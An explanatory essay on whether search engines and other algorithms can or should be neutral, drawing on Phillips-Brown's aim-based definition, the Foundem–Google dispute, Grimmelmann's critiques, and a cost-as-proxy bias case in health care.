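# Neutrality as an ideal for search engines and other algorithms

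## The dispute over neutral algorithms

Algorithmic neutrality is the idea that computer systems should rank, recommend or score things without favour. A neutral search engine would order web pages only by how well they answer a query. People have asked for neutrality from search engines, social media feeds, and the software that helps courts and employers score defendants and job applicants. The companies behind such systems often describe them as already neutral, while many critics reply that no algorithm is neutral. In *Algorithmic neutrality* (2023), the philosopher Milo Phillips-Brown agrees with the critics that most of these systems cannot be neutral, and adds that nobody should want neutrality for its own sake.

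Much of the argument grew out of the troubles of Foundem, a small British price-comparison site that Adam and Shivaun Raff started in 2005. It covered everything from clothes to flights and earned a fee whenever a shopper clicked through to a seller. By Phillips-Brown's account, Google altered its search algorithm on 26 June 2006, and foundem.com fell from the top three results to the 70s. The site had only just gone fully live. According to a BBC interview with the couple, republished by the Ghanaian news site MyJoyOnline, one of Google's automatic spam filters had penalised Foundem, pushing it down in searches central to its business, such as "price comparison".

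At ten results to a page, a site ranked in the 70s is on the eighth page, which few people visit. According to a UK government literature review (2017), the first three links get 40 to 65 per cent of desktop clicks. Google had about 90 per cent of the British search market. In a *Guardian* report that The Hindu carried, an analyst at the traffic monitor Hitwise said that a site like Foundem could get as much as 60 to 70 per cent of its traffic from Google.

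Whether Foundem deserved its fall in Google's rankings is disputed. Yahoo and Microsoft still ranked it near the top, and in December 2008 a British television programme, *The Gadget Show*, named it the country's best price-comparison site. A Google spokesman, quoted in a report carried by The Hindu, would not discuss the case but said that sites with "little value or original content" tend to fall because users dislike getting several results that show them the same thing. A comparison site has to repeat other people's product descriptions, and the Raffs answered that Google does little else itself. The International Center for Law & Economics' *The Real Reason Foundem Foundered* raised the possibility that Foundem was just a start-up with a good idea and not enough of a business behind it. The rankings on rival engines are decent evidence that the site had not got worse, but poor evidence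 about Google's motives, since other engines may penalise repetition less. Adam Raff himself saw no reason at first to suspect Google of hobbling a competitor, because in 2006 Google was hardly a serious player in online shopping.

The Raffs became suspicious later. From 2007 Google gave prominent positions to its own price-comparison results, as The Register's *When algorithms attack, does Google hear you scream?* (2009) reported, while Foundem's appeals failed. By the end of 2008 the couple had decided to fight. They set up a website, SearchNeutrality.org, in October 2009, and on 28 December Adam Raff argued in the *New York Times* that search engines should have no editorial policies except that their results be "comprehensive, impartial and based solely on relevance". The same day, the computer scientist Harry Lewis (2009), in *Search Engine Neutrality?*, compared the proposal to network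 neutrality, the rule that internet providers should carry all traffic without discriminating between sources. Foundem itself asked the US communications regulator to apply a single set of principles, non-discrimination and transparency, to both networks and search engines, in a filing quoted in eWeek's *Why Foundem Is Lost in Google Complaint to FCC*. The eWeek columnist was unpersuaded and thought it natural for Google's services to appear in Google's results.

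In *Speech Engines*, the legal scholar James Grimmelmann later traced the "search bias" controversy to Raff's article. He did not support search neutrality himself, and had argued in *Some Skepticism About Search Neutrality* (2011) that the slogan drew attention away from problems that existing law could handle better, such as antitrust and stealth marketing. The Raffs had by then complained to the European Commission. They closed Foundem in 2016, and in 2017 their complaint led to a €2.42 billion fine for Google.

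Google's spokesman and Google's accusers both said that the most relevant pages should come first, and each side accused the other, more or less openly, of wanting something else.

### Avowals and denials

By 2018 the charge against Google had shifted from commercial to political favouritism. On 11 December the House Judiciary Committee questioned its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, about bias against conservatives. Lamar Smith, a Texas Republican, cited a finding that 96 per cent of search results for "Trump" came from liberal outlets. Pichai disputed the methods of such studies. "We build our products in a neutral way," he said, according to a Reuters report published in The Express Tribune as *Google CEO spars with lawmakers on bias, privacy* (2018). He explained in another exchange that he meant Google takes the keyword and returns the information it judges most relevant. His prepared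 statement, *Written Testimony of Sundar Pichai, Chief Executive Officer, Google LLC* (2018), made a narrower promise to run the company "without political bias", which Google could keep while tilting its results towards its own shopping service. The evidence at the time favoured him on the political charge. Axios' *Fact-checking claims of Google bias at House hearing* (2018) found nothing credible to suggest that Google's engineers had programmed its algorithms to favour one ideology.

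Elon Musk, who bought Twitter in 2022, wrote that year that the platform "must be politically neutral" to deserve public trust. He did not claim that Twitter met this condition.

Phillips-Brown also quotes Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, who wrote to the same House committee in August 2024: "My goal is to be neutral". But Zuckerberg (2024) was writing about money he had given to help local authorities run the 2020 election, in a passage that begins "Apart from content moderation". The remark is therefore not evidence of what he thinks about ranking, although Phillips-Brown reads it as covering content moderation as well. Phillips-Brown's paper has better evidence about Meta. In 2016 a Facebook product director, answering a charge of political bias, said that the company wanted its News Feed to show people what interested them most and did not want to add its own point of view. Two years later a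 *Wired* reporter who had interviewed fifty-one current and former employees described the belief in Facebook as an open, neutral platform as "almost like a religious tenet" inside the company.

Others deny just as flatly that algorithms are neutral. The mathematician Cathy O'Neil wrote in 2017 that "there is no such thing as a morally neutral algorithm." Safiya Noble, whose book *Algorithms of Oppression* examines racism in search results, wrote that people think of algorithms as "benign, neutral, or objective" when they are "anything but". Kate Crawford denied that artificial intelligence is neutral in *The Atlas of AI* (2021). Pope Francis told the leaders of the G7 in 2024 that algorithms are neither objective nor neutral.

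These statements conflict less than their tone suggests. Pichai denied that Google favours a party, while O'Neil denied that any algorithm is free of moral commitments. Both could be right, since a search engine might favour neither Democrats nor Republicans and still depend on many decisions about what deserves to be seen. Finding those decisions requires looking at how a ranking is produced.

### From a query to an order

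A search engine does much of its work before anyone enters a query. Programs follow links across the web and store copies of the pages they reach in an index, which in Google's case holds billions of pages. Pichai described the rest of the process to the committee after Zoe Lofgren, a California Democrat, asked why an image search for "idiot" returned pictures of Donald Trump. His answer is in Gadgetory's *Watch Google CEO Sundar Pichai testify before Congress* (2018), a transcript of the hearing.

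It starts with the query. The engine works out what the words probably mean and takes account of context, such as the searcher's language and location, as Juniper Downs of Google explained in testimony to Congress the same year. It then pulls from the index the pages that match, and these are the candidates. On each candidate it measures a number of signals, meaning features that it can express as a number. Google used more than 200 of them. The best known is PageRank, which in its simplest description counts how many other sites link to a page. Others register how fresh the page is, how much of its text appears elsewhere on the web, even whether the spelling is correct. (Pichai listed relevance as one signal among the rest. Most writers on the subject treat the signals as clues to relevance, which is the usage here.)

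Next come the weights. A weight is a number that fixes how much a signal counts. In the simplest design the engine multiplies each signal by its weight and adds up the results, so that a page with signals s₁, s₂, … sₙ gets

score = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₙsₙ

and the engine lists the candidates from the highest score to the lowest. Modern systems combine their signals in more complicated ways and learn many of the weights from data, but the simple version is enough to show what a change of algorithm can do. Take two imaginary pages that compete for the query "cheap television", one from a comparison site and one from a shop, with three signals that each run from 0 to 1.

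| | Text match | Links from other sites | Originality of text | Score with weights 0.6, 0.3, 0.1 | Score with weights 0.4, 0.2, 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison site | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.68 | 0.52 |
| Shop | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.59 | 0.66 |

The comparison site ranks first under the first set of weights, and the shop ranks first under the second, which gives originality much more weight. The order changes even though neither page has changed and nobody has singled out either one. Google was making about 450 changes to its algorithm a year at the time of the Foundem affair. A site owner outside the company cannot easily tell whether a drop after one of these changes comes from a new weight or a deliberate penalty.

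People make choices at nearly every step of building a search engine. They decide which pages to leave out of the index, which features of a page to measure, and how to turn a loose concept like "originality" into a number. They either set the weights themselves or choose the data and the measure of success that software uses to learn them. At Google, outside raters then assess samples of the results using guidelines that the company writes and publishes.

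Staff also make exceptions to the algorithms. Some weeks after Foundem fell in Google's search results, its quality scores in AdWords, Google's advertising system, also collapsed, and its price per click rose from 5p to £5. Google restored the scores after a year of lobbying. Its staff wrote that they had "facilitated a change in the site quality evaluation", which The Register took as a euphemism for whitelisting, or exempting a site by hand. This case involved advertising rather than search, but The Register also quoted a guide in which Google told reviewers not to rate pages from several comparison sites, including Kelkoo, as offensive. Spam is one reason for such intervention and for keeping the rules secret. Grimmelmann warned that spammers would win if search algorithms were fully public. In *An interesting essay on search neutrality*, the Google engineer Matt Cutts quoted this warning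 and wrote that Grimmelmann had also identified why Google is willing to take manual action against spam.

Pichai also told the committee that no employee or group of employees could manipulate the search results. Lofgren was satisfied that nobody was secretly picking what users see, but Smith replied that the process was a human one at its base. Pichai was talking about somebody changing the answer to a particular query, and Google handled over three trillion queries a year, with 15 per cent of each day's queries being ones it had never seen before. Smith's objection was about the people who write the engine's rule, since somebody has to choose that rule even if the engine applies it consistently to every page.

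### What is in dispute

Four terms get confused in this argument, as they did when Noble put "neutral" next to "objective". Roughly, a system is neutral when nothing influences its results except its purpose, which for a search engine is relevance. It is biased when its results consistently lean towards or against certain pages, people or views, as measured against some standard. It is fair when it gives the people it affects what they are owed. It is objective when its results depend on facts about the things it ranks and not on the opinion of whoever is judging them. An engine that ranked shops by the number of letters in their names would be objective but not neutral, because the length of a name has nothing to do with relevance. The committee's chairman, Bob Goodlatte, had the same difficulty with "bias". He said at the hearing that every ranking puts one page above another, which he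 called a harmless kind of bias, but he worried about an engine that favoured the parties, ideas or products its owner liked.

Goodlatte's worry leads naturally to the view that neutrality is a goal worth pursuing. The Raffs held this view and wanted a regulator to enforce neutrality. Musk made neutrality a condition of public trust, and Google and Facebook have claimed to be neutral. Supporters of neutrality may concede that no search engine is perfectly neutral, but they think an engine is better the closer it comes. They also think that if someone shows that the owner's interests or politics influence the results, that is in itself a reason to object.

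Phillips-Brown rejects that view and calls neutrality "a false ideal and a faulty shield". He argues that neutrality in itself is neither good nor bad, and neither fair nor unfair. People can judge whether a particular value should play a particular role in the results. A value here is anything that can count for or against a result, such as truth, profit or the safety of children. People therefore learn very little from the fact that a search engine is not neutral. They need to ask which value affects the ranking, and how. He therefore disagrees with the companies, which offer neutrality as a defence, and with any critic who thinks that "not neutral" is a complaint in its own right.

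He claims that neutrality is impossible for search engines and most other systems that matter, and that it would not be worth having for its own sake even if it were possible. A reader could accept either claim without the other. No court has ever been free of error, but judges still do well to try for fewer mistakes. A defender of neutrality can likewise argue that search engines should try to be more neutral even if they can never be fully neutral, unless there is something wrong with the goal itself.

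## Neutrality as freedom from values outside a system's aim

Phillips-Brown says that none of the following is neutral, and he thinks the explanation is the same in each case. A scientist finds evidence that the virus behind a pandemic came from a major power's laboratory, but throws it away because she expects publication to set off a global conflict. Another scientist, funded by a tobacco company, ignores signs that smoking causes cancer. A tour guide whose job is to show visitors the local sights keeps taking them to shops that pay him for every customer he brings. Many modern photocopiers will not copy banknotes.

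Research aims at truth, a guided tour at showing people the sights, and a photocopier at making copies. In each case something besides the aim affects the work, whether fear of war, a sponsor's money, a kickback or the protection of the currency. He calls these values external to the aim. (Philosophers of science already describe neutral research in much this way, as research whose central steps respond only to values that lead to truth, and he borrows the pattern from them.) His general condition comes to this:

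> A system is neutral only if no value external to its aim plays any role in how it delivers its results.

The aim of a search engine is relevance, so a search engine is neutral only if no other value affects how it ranks pages. Similarly, a hiring program meant to rank applicants by qualification is not neutral if an applicant's politics, race or family connections affect the ranking. He applies the same condition to search engines that use generative AI to answer queries directly.

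The words "only if" make this a necessary condition, not a sufficient one. Suppose a programming fault makes an engine drop every page whose address contains the letter q. No value lies behind the fault, so the engine may well meet the condition, but few people would call it neutral towards the sites it drops. This does not weaken the claim that neutrality is impossible, because if nothing can meet a necessary condition, nothing is neutral. But a company could not prove its engine neutral just by showing that it meets the condition.

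The condition allows external values no influence on a system's results, but it allows them elsewhere in the business. Scientists apply for grants for many reasons without making their research less neutral, and Google can likewise run a neutral search engine purely for profit, as long as the profit motive doesn't affect the results. The condition applies to good and bad motives alike. The scientist who wants to prevent a war fails it, as does the tobacco company's scientist. The photocopier also fails it, although most people would think its refusal sensible.

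### What a search engine is for

A system's aim cannot mean whatever its owner wants, or this definition would give the wrong answer in the cases that suggested it. One could object that Google's aim is to make money. But if that made profit part of the aim of its search engine, Google could put its own shopping service above a better rival and still be neutral. The tobacco company's scientist would be neutral too, since her sponsor's sales would be part of the aim of her research.

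Phillips-Brown avoids this with a distinction from the philosopher Jessie Munton. In *Answering machines* (2022) she grants that profit-making companies run all the major search engines, and that this enormously affects how the engines work. But she denies that making a profit is part of the task of a search engine as such. It is a "contingent feature" of the ones that exist. A public library could run a search engine at a loss and it would still be a search engine. Phillips-Brown therefore separates a system's conceptual aim, which it has because of the kind of thing it is, from the contingent aims its owner has for it. Only the conceptual aim counts in his definition. For example, the conceptual aim of a photocopier that refuses to copy banknotes is still copying.

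Munton sets profit aside because she wants a standard for judging how far the profit motive distorts search results, and a standard with profit built into it couldn't do that. She argues that the task determines which criticisms are fair, giving the example that nobody blames a runner for failing to sing operetta during a race.

Most writers on search engines agree that the engines aim at relevance, but disagree about what relevance involves. Early work on information retrieval tended to equate it with user satisfaction. Munton's *Answering machines* rejects this as a complete standard. Someone might type "vehicle registration" hoping to read about vehicles of mental representation and how the senses register things, and nobody would fault the engine for returning pages about cars. Appealing to what an ideal user would want requires another standard for what makes a user ideal, and going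 by the majority would neglect people with unusual interests. Munton instead proposes that a search engine has to work out what question the searcher is asking and then find pages that help to answer it. Habgood-Coote, in *Search Engines, White Ignorance, and the Social Epistemology of Technology*, also asks whether a search engine is a source of testimony, like a witness, or a device for filtering by relevance.

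These disagreements affect what counts as neutral. Suppose a search engine tries to please a searcher by ranking pages she will agree with above pages that answer her question better. This ranking is neutral if the engine's aim is to satisfy users. But if the aim is to help answer her question, pleasing her is a value outside that aim, and the engine is not neutral.

### Rival definitions

People have meant many other things by search neutrality. Grimmelmann collected eight of them in *Some Skepticism About Search Neutrality* and rejected every one as a basis for regulation. His list reached readers well beyond law schools. Search Engine Land's *Deconstructing “Search Neutrality”* reprinted it for people who work in search marketing, and *No Search Neutrality, Please*, on the writer Kevin Kelly's blog The Technium, went through Grimmelmann's objections one at a time.

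| Principle | What it would require of a search engine | Why Grimmelmann rejected it |
|---|---|---|
| Equality | Make no distinctions between websites | People use search engines because they make distinctions |
| Objectivity | Return only the correct results | Searchers want different things, so no list is correct for everyone |
| Bias | Leave the information landscape undistorted | The web is already heavily commercial and full of spam, and an engine that added no values of its own would reproduce this |
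| Traffic | Never cut off sites that depend on search for visitors | No site has a right to its old position, and an engine may change its judgement |
| Relevance | Satisfy users as far as possible | Engines already compete to do so, and the standard is too vague for regulators to enforce |
| Self-interest | Keep the operator's own business interests out | The danger is real, but ordinary rules about disclosing commercial relationships deal with it |
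| Transparency | Disclose the ranking algorithm | Spammers and competitors would exploit it, and regulators would struggle to judge its details |
| Manipulation | Rank by general rules and never adjust individual sites | The engine could not close loopholes quickly or punish the sites that use them |

Some of Grimmelmann's rejections are stronger than others. His case against equality is conclusive, since a search engine that made no distinctions could not rank anything. Against objectivity, he asked who could say that Yahoo was correct to rank the site Foundem high and Google mistaken to rank it low, a passage Goldman highlighted in *Grimmelmann on "Search Neutrality"*. He relabels the concern about self-interest more than he refutes it. He accepted that a search engine might favour its own business, but called the remedy "just a natural application of a well-established legal norm" that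 has nothing special to do with search. A supporter of neutrality could reply that this norm is what she meant by neutrality.

A reader who commented on Cutts's post about the chapter complained more broadly that Grimmelmann had made the eight principles easier to refute by defining each one separately. The complaint has some merit, because Adam Raff's original demand combined several of them. But combining principles helps only if each one makes sense, and a regulator who could not measure relevance alone would be no better off trying to measure relevance and comprehensiveness together.

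Relevance is the principle closest to the aim-based definition, but the two differ slightly. Grimmelmann's version instructs search engines to satisfy users as well as possible, which he thought was as pointless as telling a boxer to punch harder. Phillips-Brown's condition is a prohibition: nothing except relevance may affect the ranking. A clumsy search engine can meet this condition, while an excellent one fails it if the owner's profit decides a few close calls. Grimmelmann's objection does not apply to the prohibition, because even boxers who need no telling to punch harder need rules against taking money to lose.

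Grimmelmann's other objection, that regulators could not enforce the standard, is harder to answer. Regulators need an objective standard, but search always involves guessing at the "diverse and unknown intentions" of users, as the abstract of *Some Skepticism About Search Neutrality* puts it. To show that profit had affected a ranking, a regulator would have to know what ranking relevance alone would have produced. Phillips-Brown does not dispute this. He reads Grimmelmann as saying that the relevance-based definition is unworkable as policy, not that neutrality in this sense is impossible, and he leaves policy to others. The two positions are compatible, because regulators may be unable to enforce a correct definition.

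Grimmelmann later described a version of neutrality that he thought more promising in *Some Thoughts on Antitrust, Neutrality, and Universal Search* (2012), a post on his blog, Laboratorium. He argued that neutrality would have to be a "process value", which he called impartiality: the even-handed treatment of all websites, whether they belong to the engine's friends or its rivals. In its strong form, impartiality would require engineers to change the algorithm without knowing which sites would gain or lose. He thought this a bad idea because of DecorMyEyes, a glasses seller whose owner deliberately provoked furious reviews because the attention raised his shop's rankings. Google responded with a change aimed specifically at sites like his, which strong impartiality would have ruled out. The aim-based definition would allow the change, as long as Google made it because people searching for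 glasses did not want a seller who would swindle them.

The two definitions can also disagree in the other direction. Suppose an engine excludes all gambling pages under a general rule, and the people who wrote the rule did not know which sites it would affect. The engine is strongly impartial, but it is not neutral by the aim-based definition, because some searchers want gambling pages and the engine excludes them on the basis of a value other than relevance.

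The weaker form of impartiality would forbid only changes that favour Google at its competitors' expense. Grimmelmann worried that many self-serving changes also help users. A Google map among the search results is bad for rival map services, but it saves the searcher a click. He called Google's practice of mixing its own maps, news and videos into the results "an obvious departure from neutrality, whatever your baseline". By the aim-based definition, it need not be one. If Google shows the map only because it answers the query, and would show a rival's better map on the same terms, then no external value has played a role. But outsiders can't see Google's reasons for showing the map. *Speech Engines* reports that the US Federal Trade Commission investigated those reasons and dropped this part of its antitrust investigation in 2013 because it found that the company's "primary goal" had been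 to answer queries quickly and better satisfy its users. That finding would not be enough to show that Google was neutral in Phillips-Brown's sense, since a secondary goal of beating competitors would still be an external value.

### Who decides the aim

All of this takes the system's aim for granted, which is reasonable for a photocopier, but it is much less clear what a social media feed is for. Facebook said in 2016 that its feed should show people whatever interested them most. On Phillips-Brown's reading, two Supreme Court justices likewise assumed that YouTube's aim was to meet users' interests when the Court heard *Gonzalez v. Google* in 2023. The case concerned, among other things, whether YouTube's recommendations gave an advantage to videos favouring the Islamic State. Justice Clarence Thomas compared those videos with videos about pilaf from Uzbekistan. He suggested that an algorithm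 that finds more pilaf videos for people who like pilaf is neutral in one sense, and asked how the Islamic State videos were any different. Justice Sonia Sotomayor contrasted a neutral algorithm with one that a company had designed together with the Islamic State to find recruits.

That is one of several possible aims. Suppose a woman joined a social network to keep up with her family. The software can show her a cousin's wedding photographs or an angry political video, and it predicts that she will spend longer on the video. Putting the video first is neutral if the feed's aim is to show people whatever holds their attention. But if the aim is to keep people in touch with each other, attention and the advertising money it brings in are external values, and the same ranking is not neutral. The definition doesn't settle which aim to choose. The company prefers the first, which also makes it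 more money.

It seems, then, that an owner could make any system neutral by redescribing its aim. The tour guide could say that his tours exist to bring customers to shops, and Google could say that its engine exists to show relevant pages and promote Google. Munton noticed a similar problem in evaluating search results. If one infers the question from the results, she wrote, then "any set of results will provide an optimal answer".

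Conceptual aims are meant to block this move, because they belong to the kind of system and not to its owner. Google cannot change what search engines are for just by announcing a new purpose. If it said that its engine was for advertising Google's products, it would be offering a catalogue and would have to stop calling it a search engine. This reply is good when the public already has a firm idea of the kind of system, but weaker when a company invented the product, named it and told everyone what it was for, as Facebook did with its News Feed.

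The definition also leaves open how finely to divide systems into kinds. An ordinary search engine that blocks pornography lets an external value affect its results. A search engine for children that does the same could be said to be doing its job, because pornography is not relevant to children's purposes. A manufacturer could even describe its machine as a banknote-safe copier. Phillips-Brown acknowledges that he has no room to define a conceptual aim exactly. He refers to a large literature on the functions of artefacts and relies on the idea being intuitive.

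The intuition is open to doubt even for search engines. *Speech Engines* describes three theories of what a search engine is: a conduit that connects people with websites without interfering, an editor that selects what it judges important and interesting, or an advisor that helps users reach their own goals, which is the theory Grimmelmann favours. On the editor theory, the company's opinion of what matters is part of the search engine's job, so it is hard to see how that opinion could be external to its aim. Google has used whichever description suited it. In 2006, when a website for parents and children sued over its ranking, Google's lawyer said that the company's evaluation of sites was "entirely subjective". In 2012, when Bettina Wulff, the wife of a former German president, sued over the search suggestions that appeared beside her name, Google said that they came from "several objective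 factors".

The uncertainty about aims is a bigger problem for companies that defend their systems as neutral than for Phillips-Brown. A company that has chosen its feed's aim proves very little by showing that the feed sticks to it. But Phillips-Brown also needs a system's aim to be settled, because his method is to ask which values outside that aim affect the system's results.

He also concedes in a footnote that, while his definition takes the aim as given, the aim itself may not be neutral in another sense. Building systems with certain aims may advantage some groups, ideologies or ways of life, even if nobody intends it. He cites Langdon Winner's 1980 essay "Do Artifacts Have Politics?", in which Winner argues that they do, and work on whether a state can be neutral between its citizens' ways of life.

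Somebody has to choose a system's aim, and that choice may matter more than anything that happens afterwards. Ranking pages by relevance, rather than by how much they would educate the reader, already leaves searchers to decide what they want to know. Grimmelmann defends this in *Speech Engines* as good for individual autonomy. He may be right, but his argument for that aim is a moral one, and showing that an engine pursues the aim faithfully cannot replace it.

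### Cost in place of need

In 2019 Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues published a study of a commercial algorithm that US health systems used to choose patients for extra care. The algorithm gave Black patients lower risk scores than white patients with the same need for care. *Beyond Model Interpretability* (2024) traces the problem to the designers' decision to have the algorithm predict the cost of a patient's care as a stand-in for need. Black patients in the United States have had worse access to health care, so the system has spent less on them at the same level of need. *Understanding racial bias in health using the Medical Expenditure Panel Survey data* (Singh and Natesan Ramamurthy, 2019) reports that the algorithm influenced decisions about more than 70 million people.

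Suppose two patients have the same four chronic illnesses, but one sees specialists regularly and the other can seldom get an appointment. An algorithm accurately predicts that the first will cost $12,000 next year and the second $7,000. A care programme that admits everyone with a predicted cost above $10,000 takes the first patient and turns away the second.

Whether such an algorithm is neutral depends on its aim. If the aim is to predict costs, it may be neutral, since no other value need have affected the scores. *Ethical Machine Learning in Health Care* (2020) notes that some organisations do want to identify expensive patients to reduce total spending. If the aim is to find the patients with the greatest need, the answer depends on why the designers chose cost. A hospital that chose it to save money let a value outside that aim affect the scores. If the designers mistook bills for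 a fair measure of illness, the algorithm may be neutral but wrong. The patient with the $7,000 bill misses out in all these cases, so whether the algorithm is neutral is a poor guide to whether anyone has treated her badly.

The study changed how researchers thought about choosing a target, the quantity that an algorithm learns to predict. Singh and Natesan Ramamurthy found the same bias in models they trained on a national survey of medical spending. They also found that simple corrections narrowed the gap in health between the Black and white patients the models placed in the top tenth. *Ethical Machine Learning in Health Care* suggested replacing cost with a more direct measure of need, such as the number of chronic diseases a patient has.

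Obermeyer and colleagues later wrote an *Algorithmic Bias Playbook*, which called the problem "label choice bias", a mismatch between what an algorithm should predict and what it does predict. *Patient-Centered Appraisal of Race-Free Clinical Risk Assessment* (2021) quotes their advice to concentrate on the target rather than the inputs. They argued that a patient's race or zip code may help an algorithm predict the right target, but that an algorithm predicting a biased stand-in will be biased whatever inputs it uses.

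*Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink* (2023) qualified this advice by showing that the choice of inputs can matter a good deal when the right target is unavailable. It used data released by Obermeyer and colleagues to train simple and complex models to predict cost, then tested them on something closer to need: whether doctors found at least three chronic diseases in a patient the following year. When cost was the only available target, leaving out some predictors could make the scores more equitable and more accurate about need. This is likely because the extra predictors help a model predict the part of a patient's cost that reflects access to doctors rather than illness.

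The right target is often unavailable. *Designing Equitable Algorithms* (2023) gives the example of diabetes, where a target based on doctors' diagnoses will miss people who rarely see a doctor. Blood tests can fill the gap, but only if somebody has tested the whole population and not just people who went to a clinic. A count of chronic diseases is also skewed, because it gives mild asthma as much weight as heart failure.

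## Relevance and why it leaves some rankings open

No rule tells a hospital how many mild illnesses add up to a grave one, and relevance has the same trouble. A page can suit a query well in one way and badly in another, and Phillips-Brown argues that nothing in the idea of relevance fixes how to add these ways up. The first half of his case against neutral search engines has four steps:

1. Relevance has several dimensions.
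2. No weighting of those dimensions is privileged, in the sense of being the one that relevance itself requires.
3. So some pages are incomparable in relevance: neither is more relevant overall, and they are not equally relevant.
4. So the aim of giving relevant results does not settle which of those pages should come first.

The second half adds that an engine has to put one of them first anyway, and that some other value must then decide.

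Phillips-Brown names four dimensions of relevance and expects that there are more. The first is aboutness, or whether a page is about the subject of the query. For the query "hurricane", this includes an account of how hurricanes form but not one of the nutritional value of mushrooms. Salience is prominence, so Hurricane Katrina is more salient than Hurricane Hortense, an unremarkable storm. Similarity covers neighbouring topics, so tornadoes count for more than forest fires. Informativeness is how much a reader can learn from a page about whatever is relevant in the other three ways.

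Step 1 is the easiest to accept. Researchers in information retrieval also divide relevance into parts, though differently. *Criteria-Based LLM Relevance Judgments* (Farzi and Dietz, 2025) uses language models to grade search results for exactness, coverage, topicality and contextual fit. It cites an older scheme with five dimensions (algorithmic, topical, cognitive, situational and affective) and another, for conversational systems, with twenty-one criteria.

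### Two pages about hurricanes

Phillips-Brown imagines two pages that compete for the query. Page one is long and covers how hurricanes form, Hurricane Hortense and forest fires. Page two is short and covers Hurricane Katrina and tornadoes. He gives no numbers, so the table uses invented scores out of 10 to show what a weighting does. It also adds a third page, a hotel's website that mentions a hurricane once.

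| | Aboutness | Salience | Similarity | Informativeness | Score with equal weights | Score with weights 0.3, 0.2, 0.1, 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Page one | 8 | 2 | 3 | 9 | 5.5 | 6.7 |
| Page two | 5 | 9 | 8 | 3 | 6.25 | 5.3 |
| Hotel's page | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Page two comes first with equal weights, and page one comes first when aboutness and informativeness count for more. In general, if w₁ to w₄ are the weights in the order of the columns, page one comes first exactly when

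3w₁ + 6w₄ > 7w₂ + 5w₃

because it leads by 3 points on aboutness and 6 on informativeness, and trails by 7 on salience and 5 on similarity. The hotel's page comes last whatever the weights are.

Some weightings are plainly wrong. A weighting that counted only similarity could send someone who typed "hurricane" to a page about tornadoes. A weighting is *admissible* if relevance to the query does not rule it out, and the order of two pages is *settled* if it is the same under all admissible weightings. The hotel's page has a settled place below the other two. If both weightings in the table are admissible, the order of pages one and two is not settled.

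One page can rank definitely below another without being worse in every respect. Suppose a fourth page scores 2, 3, 2 and 4. It is a point ahead of page one on salience and behind on everything else, so page one still comes first under any weighting that gives salience less than half the total. If relevance rules out giving salience as much as half the weight, the order is settled. Phillips-Brown allows for such cases, since he claims only that having several dimensions sometimes makes pages incomparable. He accepts that pages about LeBron James are more relevant to the query "LeBron James" than his own academic website is.

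Even equal weights, which may look like the obvious default for an impartial engineer, produce a ranking that depends on how she has divided relevance up. If she splits informativeness into breadth and depth, and each page keeps its old score on both, equal weights over the five dimensions put page one ahead by 6.2 to 5.6. The scores also assume a common scale, on which a point of salience is worth as much as a point of aboutness before any weighting, but nobody has a unit for comparing the two. If she had scored salience out of 5 and the rest out of 10, equal weights over the original four dimensions would have put page one ahead by 5.25 to 5.125.

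Engineers make such choices routinely. In one version of Farzi and Dietz's system, a language model grades a passage from 0 to 3 on each of the four criteria, and the program converts the total of these grades into a relevance label. A total of 10 to 12 earns a 3, 7 to 9 a 2, and 5 or 6 a 1. A passage that answers the query exactly and stays on its subject but scores nothing for coverage or context has grades of 3, 3, 0 and 0. Its total of 6 earns a label of 1, while a middling passage with grades of 2, 2, 2 and 1 totals 7 and earns a 2.

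The researchers tuned these cut-offs to match human judgements of relevance. One could answer step 2 the same way, by privileging whichever weighting best reproduces those judgements, but this would copy the trade-offs the judges must have made between dimensions without justifying them. The fit is also looser than system rankings suggest. Farzi and Dietz report that language-model judges regularly rank whole search systems much as human judges do, with a rank correlation above 0.9, but agreement on labels is only about 0.40 by Cohen's kappa, on which 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. Two weightings could therefore both pass the usual test, which compares rankings of systems, and still label particular pages differently.

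### What the searcher is after

A better answer to step 2 starts from the searcher's purpose. Phillips-Brown borrows an example from the philosopher Alan Garfinkel, in which a priest asks the imprisoned bank robber Willie Sutton why he robbed banks. Sutton replies that that's where the money is. The priest wanted to know why Sutton stole at all, but Sutton explained why he stole from banks rather than somewhere else. Two people who type "Why did Sutton rob banks?" into a search engine may differ in the same way. One needs pages about the takings, the difficulty and the risk of prison, while the other needs pages about Sutton's motives, character and religious background. So a page is relevant only relative to a purpose, and the objector concludes that the searcher's purpose supplies the weights.

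Phillips-Brown accepts that relevance depends on purpose but denies that purpose always determines the weights. His counterexample is a child who looks up hurricanes out of general curiosity. Her purpose is exploratory, and it doesn't settle whether Katrina's fame should count for more than a thorough account of how storms form.

However, he makes the objector's task harder than necessary by having her claim that purposes always fully determine the weights. A purpose can settle the order of two pages without fixing any weight exactly. Suppose a student has to explain tomorrow how hurricanes form. Perhaps the student's purpose requires only that aboutness and informativeness together carry at least three quarters of the weight. Page one then comes first under every weighting that meets this requirement.

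The child's curiosity also rules out some weightings, such as one that ignores informativeness, but both weightings in the table seem consistent with it. The objector could insist that one page would please the child more or teach her more, but that is a claim about enjoyment or learning rather than relevance, and learning also has several dimensions. A search engine may have to order millions of pages, and even a narrow range of admissible weightings is likely to leave some close pairs unsettled. One such pair is enough for step 4. How much this matters in practice depends on how often such pairs appear near the top of the results, and there is little evidence about that in the argument. Phillips-Brown suspects that many searches are partly exploratory but offers no measurement.

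The weights may also depend on more than the searcher's purpose. If *Answering machines* is right that satisfying users is not the only standard, somebody has to weigh the other standards against that purpose.

*Search Plurality* (Dudy 2025) accepts that pages are often incomparable and proposes that exploratory searches return labelled categories instead of a ranked list, laid out so that no position implies superiority. A tenant who asks who can help her avoid eviction would see categories for news about legal cases and relief, activist groups and what they offer, and blog discussions. This would suit the curious child. But each category's size on the screen reflects how many items it contains, which is another way of ranking, and Dudy concedes that somebody must decide which perspectives to include.

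### Whether one page must be more relevant

Step 3 requires that there be no privileged weighting, but it also assumes that one page can be neither more relevant than another, nor less relevant, nor equally relevant. Dorr, Nebel and Zuehl (2023) reject this kind of assumption in *The case for comparability*. They argue that if it makes sense to apply a comparative such as "better" or "funnier" to two things at all, then either one has more of the quality or they have it equally. On their view, either one hurricane page is more relevant than the other or they are equally relevant, even if nobody can tell which.

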